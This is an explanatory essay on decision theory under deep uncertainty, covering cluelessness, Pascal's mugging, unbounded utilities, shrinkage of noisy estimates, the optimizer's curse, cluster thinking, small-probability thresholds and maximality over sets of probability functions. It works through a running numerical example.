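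That intuition is sound when swapping the two options would change nothing the agent has evidence about. Helping and walking past both disturb other people's timing, and nothing suggests that either disturbance is more likely to produce dictators. The doubling-time case is different, because 20 years is in the middle of the range on one scale but not on the other. If a symmetry disappears when the agent changes the scale, it came from the description rather than the evidence.

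### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks the symmetry holds in the old woman's case, which is one of simple cluelessness. It fails in complex cases, such as Greaves's example of malaria nets, because the reasons on the two sides do not mirror each other.

The claim that moving a hand to the left will cause a hurricane in Bangladesh has an exact counterpart, that keeping the hand still will cause it. Arguments that the world is overpopulated have no such counterparts among arguments that it is underpopulated. For example, a worry about farmland and a hope for more inventors depend on different facts, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the other. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's concern that when foreign donors pay for basic health services, governments may provide less and citizens may demand less of them. Nobody has a matching argument that withholding the money would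 have the same effect.

One can still describe the situation so that it looks symmetric, because each side has serious arguments and there is no agreed way to compare them. Greaves replies that it stops looking symmetric once one examines the arguments themselves. No plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its opposite whenever the arguments are inconclusive. For example, a historian who cannot settle whether a king was murdered does not have to set the probability at exactly one half.

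In a simple case the symmetry fixes *q*, but in a complex case an agent can reach *q* = 0.50 only by judging how the arguments balance, and could have reached 0.47 with equal care. Greaves says that the complex cases trouble people in practice. Many who would otherwise give generously to charity give less or nothing because they want more confidence that their money would do good.

### Pascal's mugging

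*Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines a case where the stakes, unlike the damage from a hurricane, have no limit. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. For scale, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger again.

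The threat is absurdly improbable, but it is hard to justify a probability low enough to offset the number of lives at stake. One well-known method of assigning priors gives lower probability to hypotheses that need longer computer programs to describe them. A very short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3, so a hypothesis about that many people can be fairly simple. The probability of such hypotheses therefore shrinks far more slowly than the number of lives grows.

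Yudkowsky named the problem after Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that even a small chance of eternal reward justifies believing in God. Critics of the wager reply that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists. Because all the rewards are infinite, it is easy to claim that they cancel. With finite rewards, the agent has to subtract one expected value from the other, and any slight difference in credence between two opposite stories, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else. A person would dismiss both stories, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI that calculated these probabilities would let "tiny differentials" between them determine what it did.

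Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay back a larger sum.

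The mugger then says he has magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise he made that night, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for them. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days, less the one day he gives up. Pascal counts every happy day equally and has no aversion to risk, so he hands over the wallet. His mistake, if he made one, was to name a single probability before he knew the size of the promise, which he had avoided doing when they were talking about money.

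### Many muggers

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, the philosophers Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue and use cancellation to argue that Pascal can keep his wallet. A passer-by points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the mugger's offer. This is outlandish, but Pascal sees no reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. He had been counting the fantastic outcomes of paying but not those of refusing.

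Hiller and Hasan call a possibility salient for a decision once the agent has included it in its calculation. They allow the agent to discount a newly salient possibility if the agent can find a counterpart it had left out, one that depends on the opposite choice and has the same probability and value. For instance, the wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if Pascal hands it over, or in Pascal's own sink if he keeps it. As far as Pascal can tell, these are equally likely. If the mugger describes a series of rewards, each needs its own counterpart.

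The mugger protests that this would let people ignore ordinary dangers. He might knock Pascal out in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on, and each of these possibilities is very unlikely. But stepping back makes every one of them less likely and makes no matching set of attacks more likely, so Pascal has to count them all, and he steps back. He should also count the slight harm that emissions from a pointless drive might do to the climate, because they are more likely to do harm than good. Hiller and Hasan reject the simpler policy of ignoring a possibility just because its probability is tiny.

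They also explain why Pascal should not give the mugger's story extra credence just because he has heard it. Describing a possibility draws his attention to it but doesn't make it more likely. They argue that the offer itself is evidence against the mugger. Someone who could create quadrillions of happy days would hardly need a wallet, so the offer is more likely to come from a fraud. If a fraud were a thousand times more likely than a genuine magician to make such an offer, hearing it should divide the odds that the mugger is genuine by a thousand.

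This makes it likely that the mugger is lying, but it does not show that the rewards cancel. Pascal needs to know whether he is more likely to get the reward by paying or by refusing. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader saw no reason why refusing should make deaths more likely rather than less, so the two possibilities "would seem to cancel out". Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If that is even slightly true of magicians, the mugger's promise favours paying, however unlikely he is to be a magician.

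With Bostrom's numbers, Pascal should pay if refusing would make the reward more than 1% less likely. Suppose the chance of the reward is 10⁻¹⁶ if he pays and 1% lower if he refuses. Paying then raises the chance by 10⁻¹⁸, which is worth one happy day, exactly the value of the wallet. Hiller and Hasan can answer that a magician might just as well be testing people and reward those who refuse. But this answer works only if the chances of a reward for paying and for refusing match to within 1%, and their argument gives Pascal no way to check that they do.

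### Arguments about the far future

Many people who want to dismiss the mugger do not want to dismiss every argument about a small chance of an enormous benefit. Cancelling seems to offer a way to distinguish the mugger's argument from the others. Suppose a donor is choosing between bed nets and an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. A child saved by the nets might grow up to avert a catastrophe, so both gifts have some chance of preventing extinction. But the route through the child needs more unlikely steps than the direct one, so the chances are unequal and do not cancel. If the donor compares bed nets with the mugger's offer, it is hard to say which is more likely to bring about some miracle.

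On this view, an argument about the far future is not cancelled if there is a specific reason to think that one act affects the outcome more than another. The argument is then worth considering, but it may still be wrong. An organisation that tries to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely, and if there are good reasons to expect either result, the donor again faces a complex case.

The difference between the mugger and the future of humanity is not always clear. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint, claiming no magical powers but citing the tiny, realistic chances that everyday acts affect humanity's long-term future. Hiller and Hasan read Balfour as showing that expected utility theory would have people devote even their smallest decisions to that future. They say their own reply works only where the risks to future people are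 symmetric. They believe at least some of Balfour's risks are, but they leave their reasons for another occasion. Until someone gives those reasons, a person who accepts their method still has to examine such risks case by case.

### How exact the match must be

Small mismatches hardly matter when the stakes are modest. If moving a hand raised the chance of a hurricane that would kill 10,000 people by one in a trillion, the expected loss would be a hundred-millionth of a life. The same mismatch becomes important as the stakes grow. In the running example, if the unstable hypothesis still has a probability of 0.02, the break-even value of *q* is 0.5 − 245/*S*, where *S* is the amount the agent might gain or lose by acting.

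| Possible gain or loss | Break-even *q* | Room below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.4755 | 0.0245 |
| 100,000 | 0.49755 | 0.00245 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.499755 | 0.000245 |

Each time the stakes grow tenfold, the agent has to know *q* ten times more precisely. Even an agent that started at exactly 0.50 could not expect to stay there as it learned more. With stakes of 10,000, it should switch from acting to waiting if it sees evidence that is 11% more likely under the unfavourable version than under the favourable one. With stakes of 100,000, evidence that is 1% more likely is enough.

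Yudkowsky made this objection to cancelling in a LessWrong comment on Pentashagon's *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (2013), where he mentioned that he had deleted another comment saying that opposite hypotheses ought to cancel. He argues that there is no reason why all hypotheses with vast stakes should cancel to the last decimal place and keep doing so whatever evidence comes in. They would do so only if this were added as "a literal added axiom", which he thinks would be false and would lead to poorly calibrated probabilities.

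He is right about hypotheses in general. If some hidden being rewards people for their acts, it might seem slightly more likely to reward generosity than meanness. With high enough stakes, an agent that acted on this slight difference would spend its life trying to please hypothetical beings. The objection has less force against Greaves's simple cases, where equal credence follows from the agent having the same evidence about both options. Most of what it later learns about the weather will bear equally on moving a hand and keeping it still. But a mugger's promise is about only one option, so the agent's evidence about the two differs.

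### When the sum has no value

In the cases so far, the agent could add everything up, even if the answer was fragile. Hiller and Hasan also describe a case where it cannot. Their Pascal puts the chance that the mugger could deliver *x* days of bliss at 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000). The chance falls about as fast as the reward grows, so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day of bliss. He also guesses that the mugger will promise exactly *x* days with probability 1/2ˣ. On these assumptions, the whole offer is worth almost nothing.

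Then the mugger's boss arrives and says that whenever the mugger promises *x* days, 2ˣ of his colleagues silently promise the same. This cancels the factor of 1/2ˣ, so every large value of *x* now adds about a millionth of a day to the total. There are infinitely many such values, so the total grows without limit. Pascal thinks the boss's story is extremely unlikely and divides everything by 1,000 quadrillion, but the total is still infinite. Pascal could instead choose a probability that falls exponentially, but the mugger points out that he would be choosing it only to avoid paying.

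If the hypotheses include losses as well as gains, the total may never settle. Suppose the *n*th hypothesis has probability 1/2ⁿ and a payoff of 3ⁿ, which is a gain when *n* is odd and a loss when *n* is even. Each contribution is 1.5 times the size of the one before. The running total is +1.5 after one hypothesis, −0.75 after two, +2.63 after three and −2.44 after four. An agent that kept considering more hypotheses would change its mind each time and have no good place to stop. If the payoffs grew more slowly than the probabilities shrank, later hypotheses would matter less and less and the total would settle.

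In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that an agent faces this problem whenever its utilities are computable and unbounded, if it gives a positive probability to every environment that fits its evidence and that a computer program could describe. De Blanc assumes that a computer could calculate a positive lower limit on the probability for each program.

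He then takes the largest output that any of the first *n* programs produces for a given input. As *n* increases, this maximum infinitely often exceeds every function that a computer can calculate. From these programs de Blanc builds environments whose utilities, positive or negative, are at least as large in size. Infinitely many of these utilities are larger in size than one divided by the environment's probability, so each contributes at least 1 or at most −1 to the sum. The sum therefore cannot converge, because its terms do not shrink towards zero. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function gives such an agent well-defined expected utilities only if the function is bounded, meaning that its values stay within fixed upper and lower limits.

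De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. The proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption, since it is like caring about one's perception of one's family rather than about the family. The result therefore does not automatically apply to someone who cares about lives they will never see.

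Pairing each hypothesis with its opposite does not solve the problem, because there may be several ways to pair them, and the total can depend on which one the agent uses. For example, grouping the endless sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … makes every pair cancel, and the total seems to be 0. Grouping it as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … also makes every pair cancel but leaves the first 1 unpaired, so the total seems to be 1.

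The order of the terms can matter even when they shrink towards zero. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, although the player wins at most $4 three times out of four, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Nover and Hájek changed the payoffs to create the Pasadena game. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* dollars when *n* is odd and pays that amount when *n* is even.

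Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69. If the player instead repeatedly adds the next gain and then the next four losses, the same numbers add up to 0. With five losses after each gain, the total is about −0.11. So whether the same game is worth playing depends on the order in which the player adds the numbers.

*Putting Expectations in Order* (2007), a reply to Nover and Hájek, argues that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that the problem here is that it gives several conflicting verdicts. The coin tosses happen in a particular order, but an agent listing the ways it might be living in a simulation has no such order to follow.

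De Blanc suggests several solutions, including considering fewer hypotheses, but he thinks the simplest may be to use a bounded utility function. This would be hard to accept for many people who think saving a life is worth the same however many others have already been saved. A bounded utility function also guarantees only that the sum exists. The running example has just three possible payoffs from acting, so its sum always exists, yet the decision still changes at *q* = 0.4755.

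Another approach is to assign lower probabilities to hypotheses with vast stakes. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky says that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real problem, because he would readily put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. The difficulty comes from hypotheses whose stakes grow much faster than their complexity. Building on a suggestion of Hanson's, he discusses lowering a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of people it would let the agent affect. Very few people can ever be able to decide the fate of a huge number of others, so anyone should think it unlikely that they are one of them.

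With such a penalty, the match would not have to become more exact as the stakes grow. In the running example, if the stakes rose to 100,000 and the probability of the unstable hypothesis fell to 0.002, the break-even *q* would still be about 0.475. But the penalty can make an agent refuse to learn. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who promises to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives and tears open the sky to prove his powers. His listener still gives the promise no real credence, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome so low a prior. The same listener, a physicist, later rejects a colleague's well-confirmed equations because they imply that people alive today could affect that many descendants.

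Yudkowsky thinks the penalty may lead to more sensible behaviour than this with further reasoning, and he says he sees no better prior than one that penalises both complexity and the number of people affected. An agent using that prior in the running example would still need to know *q* to within two or three percentage points.

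## Treating the estimate as noise

An agent that cannot make the opposite versions cancel can still ask how far to trust its estimate of *q*. Suppose the agent in the running example builds a model of the unstable hypothesis and gets *q* = 0.47. The hypothesis then contributes −12 to the expected difference, so the agent should wait. But a slightly different model would have given 0.50 or 0.53, which suggests that the −12 is mostly error. Some writers would treat the −12 like a reading from a poor instrument and move it towards what the agent had reason to expect before building the model, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage.

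### Pulling an estimate towards the prior

Let θ be the contribution that the agent would calculate if it could analyse its present evidence without mistakes. The agent's prior for θ is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation τ. The model then produces an estimate *x*, which equals θ plus an error. The error averages zero and follows a bell curve of its own, with standard deviation σ. By Bayes's theorem, the agent's new credence in each value of θ is proportional to

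exp[−(θ − *m*)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(*x* − θ)² / 2σ²].

The left-hand factor measures how well a value of θ fits the prior, and the right-hand factor measures how well it fits the estimate. Their product is another bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where (θ − *m*)/τ² = (*x* − θ)/σ². Solving for θ gives

adjusted estimate = *m* + *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight *w* is close to 1 when the error is small compared with the spread of the prior, and close to 0 when the error is large.

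Suppose the agent expected the hypothesis to contribute nothing, so *m* = 0, and the error's standard deviation is twice the prior's. Then *w* = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The contribution shrinks from −12 to −2.4, the expected difference becomes 9.8 − 2.4 = +7.4, and the agent should act. Moving *q* from 0.47 to 0.494 would have the same effect.

| Error's standard deviation, as a multiple of the prior's | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted contribution | Expected difference |
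|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −12 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −9.6 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −6 | +3.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −2.4 | +7.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.2 | +8.6 |

Acting is better whenever the error's standard deviation is more than about 47% of the prior's, so the agent doesn't need to know exactly how noisy its model is. Shrinkage also keeps small revisions to the model from reversing the decision. At a weight of 0.2, the model's estimate of *q* would have to be below about 0.38 before the agent should wait, whereas without shrinkage any estimate below 0.4755 is enough.

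### The optimizer's curse

An agent has a further reason to distrust an estimate if it chose the option because the estimate was high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagined three options that are all worth zero. The agent's estimates of them are correct on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent always picks the option with the highest estimate, it will expect to gain 0.85 on average and will gain nothing. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, because having more options makes it more likely that one has a large error in its favour.

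The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the agent's choice then depends more on their true values and less on noise. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper put the average disappointment in this case at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction raised it to 0.54 after a reader noticed a mistake in the simulation. Even when the true values are two units apart, the corrected figure is 0.21, so the curse fades more slowly than first reported.

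Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The agent therefore overestimates its choice by at least as much as it overestimates the best option, and its error on the best option averages zero.

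Errors that affect every option equally do no harm, because they leave the comparison unchanged. But in the running example, waiting is always worth 0, so any error affects only the estimate for acting. Suppose acting is also worth 0, and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 20. An agent that acts whenever the estimate is positive will expect to gain an average of about 8 per decision, counting the times it waits, but will actually gain nothing.

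Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the agent may be expecting too much from its decisions without making bad ones. If every estimate is equally noisy and the agent has the same prior for every option, shrinking the estimates toward the prior mean doesn't change how the options rank. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the effects of charities average 0 with a standard deviation of 10. A charity with an estimated effect of 12 and a standard error of 5 shrinks to 9.6, while one with an estimated effect of 30 and a standard error of 20 shrinks to 6. Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by the adjusted estimates, which removes the average disappointment if the prior is right.

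### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, applied this reasoning to donations in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses together and use the result as the expected value, on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. He compares this to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

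Karnofsky uses the same method against Pascal's mugging. He sets the prior's mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. The mugger's offer has an estimated value of *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The estimate's weight is then 1/(1 + *X*²), and the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). An offer of 1 is worth 0.5, an offer of 10 about 0.1, and an offer of 1,000 about 0.001, so the more the mugger promises, the less Pascal should pay. By contrast, a donor who applies a fixed discount by assuming a 99.99% chance that the offer is worthless still values it at 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as the promise grows.

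In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, but thought Karnofsky's bell curve was the wrong kind of prior for the mugging. A bell curve makes extreme effects almost impossible. If its standard deviation is 1, an effect above 10 has a chance of less than one in 10²³. The mugger's offer fails largely because Karnofsky had all but ruled out such effects before hearing it. Even for health programmes, Ord considered a bell curve on a logarithmic scale only a useful approximation, since some programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost.

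### Many arguments of limited weight

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky said that his earlier defence had shortcomings. A sequence thinker puts a best guess for every question into a single model and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which option each one supports, and gives less weight to perspectives whose conclusions are less likely to survive further investigation.

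Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between vaccinating children against rotavirus and funding research that might help people colonise space. As a sequence thinker, the donor cuts the estimate of the research's value by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts favour the vaccines, and by another 95% because vaccination charities have a better record. These cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the research still comes out ahead because the original estimate was so large. A cluster thinker would count the estimate as one uncertain point for the research, against several firmer points for the vaccines. To a cluster thinker, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another would carry no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

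In the running example, a cluster thinker might cap the unstable hypothesis's contribution at 5 in either direction. The expected difference would then stay between +4.8 and +14.8, and the agent would act whatever the value of *q*. Shrinkage with a fixed weight sets no such cap. At a weight of 0.2, a model with *q* = 0 would still contribute −40 and reverse the decision.

Karnofsky worries mainly about unnoticed mistakes. Hanson's argument for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) depends on ten propositions, each of which he gives a probability between 50% and 80%. If one of them actually had a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed an equally unlikely condition, his conclusion would no longer follow. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems combine several models and stop any one from dominating. He also thinks that a drunk person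 with a clever argument for jumping from a height should distrust the argument, however great the promised benefit.

The cryonics example supports scepticism about plans that need every step to work, because a missed condition can only make such a plan less likely to succeed. It gives less guidance about an unstable hypothesis, where a missed step could turn a loss into a gain or the reverse.

Robert Wiblin objected in the comments that limiting an argument's weight can make people ignore important discoveries. Suppose donors who think that nothing exists beyond the solar system give a space-colonisation charity full marks for potential impact, but still prefer another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than they thought. The space charity already has full marks, so the donors don't change their decision. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails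 less often than sequence thinking, but fails when the most is at stake. Karnofsky answered that an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged. Nick Beckstead worried that a well-run opera charity might outrank an average vaccination charity. Karnofsky replied that certainty only limits how much an argument can count, so a moderately certain argument about something very important can still count for a lot.

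By 2014 Karnofsky also thought he had sometimes been too sceptical. He at first resisted arguments for giving to poor countries rather than rich ones, for letting workers move more freely between countries, and for worrying about certain global catastrophes, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He came to think all three extremely important after learning that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised. He recommended sequence thinking for finding and testing ideas, and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

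### Ignoring small probabilities

A cruder way to limit the influence of speculative hypotheses is to ignore any possibility whose probability falls below some threshold. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this rule in 2019. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) illustrates the rule's appeal with a donor who can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A donor who treats the 10⁻¹⁸ chance as zero will save the 1,000 lives.

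An online essay, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, bases the threshold on how many chances a person gets. Someone who accepted a gamble every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion of them. If each had a 10⁻²¹ chance of paying off, that person would almost certainly never win, however high the average return. The essay suggests ignoring a gamble if a person could expect to win it less than once in a lifetime. Its author admits this threshold is probably too high, because it implies that people shouldn't wear seat belts.

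The rule also depends on how the agent groups outcomes. A commenter on the essay imagines that eating badly adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the diseases one at a time might ignore them all, although the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

To avoid this problem, philosophers have proposed grouping outcomes by their value. In this method, called tail discounting, an agent ignores the best outcomes if its chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and ignores the worst outcomes if its chance of doing at least that badly is below it. Barrett describes a difficulty that Petra Kosonen discussed in 2022. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever the donor does. If the donor funds the research, the total chance of such a future is slightly above 1%, which is too high to ignore, so the donor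 should fund it. Barrett prefers to apply the threshold to the difference the donor makes, which again has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸. Kosonen and other philosophers have also argued that refusing such long shots leads to even stranger results, but Barrett thinks that accepting them leads to nearly identical problems.

None of these versions would change the decision in the running example. The unstable hypothesis has a probability of 0.02, and each version of that hypothesis has a probability of about 0.01. Both figures are far above any threshold low enough that people would still buy fire insurance, so the agent would keep the contribution of −12 and wait. A threshold removes outcomes because they are improbable, whereas shrinkage reduces estimates because they are unreliable. Shrinkage would leave a lottery's published one-in-300-million chance of a jackpot unchanged, but a threshold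 might remove it. Thresholds also create difficulties for probabilities close to the cutoff.

### Shrinking the same estimate twice

An agent should shrink an estimate only if the estimate doesn't already account for the prior. Suppose 0.47 is the agent's best guess after considering its model, how often such models mislead, and what it expected beforehand. The agent should then wait, because shrinking the estimate again would count the prior twice. Repeated shrinking could turn −12 into −2.4 and then −0.48, until the hypothesis had almost no influence.

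Shrinkage is therefore compatible with acting on a best guess, because it is one way of reaching that guess. Ord made a similar point to Karnofsky, saying that hardly anyone disputes that donors should maximise expected value if they calculate it correctly. It can be hard to tell whether someone has already made the adjustment because, as Carl Shulman noted in a comment on GiveWell's 2014 post, people often don't say whether a figure comes from one model or reflects everything they believe.

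### How wide the prior should be

The amount of shrinkage depends on how much true effects vary, and people can disagree widely about this. In the comments on GiveWell's 2011 post, David Barry took an estimate that certain health charities save a life for about $100 and assumed that this put them in the top 5% of charities of their kind. If the middle 95% of those charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of only ten, a typical one needs about $260.

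With an unstable hypothesis, the prior may also widen as the stakes grow. Karnofsky's answer to the mugger assumes that the prior keeps the same width while the error grows with the size of the promise. But an agent that takes the unstable hypothesis seriously already accepts that the effects could be enormous. Suppose the stakes in the running example rise from 10,000 to 100,000, while the agent's uncertainty about *q* stays the same. The prior for the contribution and the error both widen tenfold, so the weight is still 0.2. At *q* = 0.47, the contribution shrinks from −120 to −24. The expected difference is −14.2, so the agent should wait even after the shrinkage.

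Statisticians can estimate the right width for a prior when they have enough comparable results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model that gives each experiment's prior its own width, so it can shrink some estimates more than others while still using what the experiments have in common. Nobody has a similar collection of results for hypotheses about the far future or living in a simulation.

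### Noisy estimates of large effects

A noisy estimate is not evidence that the true effect is small. If the unstable hypothesis holds, acting either gains or loses 10,000. The adjusted contribution of −2.4 is close to zero only because the hypothesis is improbable and the possible gains and losses nearly offset each other. Shrinkage also barely weakens the case for investigating, since learning which version is correct would still be worth about 96.

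Combining confident models that disagree can also hide a large effect. Beckstead asked Karnofsky about two models, one that puts an action's value at 1,000, give or take 10, and another that puts it at 10,000, give or take 100. Weighting each model by its precision, as in the shrinkage formula, gives about 1,089, which is almost nine standard deviations from the lower figure and almost ninety from the higher one. Karnofsky thought this result reasonable because the model with the lower figure is much more precise. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that when two confident models differ this much, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the true value is unlikely to lie between them. Cotton-Barratt's argument is more convincing, since the combined figure has almost no chance of being right under either model.

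### Where the prior is centred

The noisier the estimate, the more the answer depends on the mean of the prior. When the estimate has a weight of 0.2, the prior mean has four times as much. The calculation above set this mean at zero, which amounts to assuming that *q* was 0.50 before the agent built its model. If the mean were −9.25 (a *q* of about 0.477), the adjusted contribution would be −9.8 and the two options would be equally good. The agent can now tolerate a larger error in its model, but it needs to know its prior for *q* to within about two and a half percentage points. Greaves denies that any symmetry fixes that prior at exactly one half in cases such as the malaria nets.

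Ben-Haim describes Smith and Winkler's remedy, then asks where the agent would get the probability distributions it requires. Karnofsky mostly relies on intuition. He thinks his brain draws on more past experience than he could list, and that a formal prior based only on what he could justify might be less accurate. He admits that people can use gut feelings as an excuse to believe what they want. A donor may well know from experience that few charities can save a life for $100, but anyone is unlikely to know from experience whether the prior for an unstable hypothesis should be 0.50 or 0.477.

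## Leaving the comparison open, or setting part of it aside

If an agent cannot say whether its prior for *q* should be 0.50 or 0.477, it may have no good reason to settle on any single number. Some philosophers think it should instead let its beliefs cover a range of values, and then ask what it can still conclude about its options.

### Sets of probability functions

A probability function assigns a credence to every claim an agent considers. A representor is a set of these functions that represents the agent's beliefs when the evidence doesn't single out one of them. In an example from *A note against the maximality rule*, the functions in an agent's representor assign probabilities between 0.45 and 0.65 to the claim that a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. The agent does not regard 0.55 as its best guess, or think the middle values more likely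 than the ends. If it gave the values weights, it could average them into a single credence.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for representing beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one. First, people who know they have overlooked relevant possibilities can often see that any exact figure they write down is arbitrary. Second, when the evidence is thin or conflicting, many functions fit it, so a set of all of them reflects the evidence better than a single function does. Like Mogensen, Kollin and colleagues object to averaging the functions, because demanding exact weights after admitting that exact credences are arbitrary "borders on incoherence".

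A wide representor is different from a fragile credence. Lewis's donor has a fragile credence, meaning a best guess that the donor expects to change with more thought. According to *Should you go with your best guess?*, suspending judgment is the mark of an indeterminate belief, so an agent with a wide representor has no best guess.

There is no settled rule for how wide a representor should be. Roger White formulated the idea that it should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open, but Mogensen describes a counterexample by James Joyce. Someone draws a coin with one black side and one grey side from an urn, knowing only that each coin in the urn biased towards black is matched by another equally biased towards grey. The chance of grey on this coin could be anything, yet their credence in grey should be exactly one half. Evidential symmetry can therefore fix an exact credence,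 even for someone who uses representors.

### The maximality rule

An agent with a representor gets a separate expected value for each option under each probability function. Write EV(*a*, *P*) for the expected value of option *a* under function *P*. Maximality is then the following rule:

*a* is permissible unless some available option *b* has EV(*b*, *P*) > EV(*a*, *P*) for every *P* in the representor.

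Suppose the evidence in the running example allows *q* to be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected difference between acting and waiting then ranges from −30.2 to +49.8. Neither option is better under every function, so the agent may do either. The table shows how the verdict depends on the range.

| Range of *q* | Expected difference | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.52 | +1.8 to +17.8 | Acting only |
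| 0.45 to 0.55 | −10.2 to +29.8 | Either |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | −30.2 to +49.8 | Either |
| 0.30 to 0.47 | −70.2 to −2.2 | Waiting only |

An agent in the middle rows does not think the two options equally good. If it did, an extra payment of 1 for acting would make acting the better option. With *q* between 0.4 and 0.6, even a payment of 10 would leave a range of −20.2 to +59.8, so the agent could still choose either option. Only a payment above 30.2 would make acting better under every function.

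Mogensen finds maximality attractive because it doesn't impose a preference where the agent has none. But when there are three or more options, it can permit one that is not the best under any function in the representor, which he sees as a fault. A stricter rule, which he calls the liberal rule, permits an option only if it is best under at least one function. With only two options, the rules agree. Mogensen thinks every rival to maximality has drawbacks too. Maxmin, for example, ranks options by their lowest expected value, and he considers it too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding would replace maximality's yes-or-no verdict with a matter of degree.

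### Charities and the long run

Mogensen applies maximality to the choice between bed nets and wishes. He argues that under any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their effects on the distant future. He cites Bostrom's estimate, which Bostrom considers conservative, that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Saving children from malaria may affect population, economic growth and the pace of invention, and each of these could raise or lower that risk. If the risk is very slightly higher with the nets under even one function in the donor's representor, granting wishes has the higher expected value under that function, so maximality doesn't require the donor to prefer the nets.

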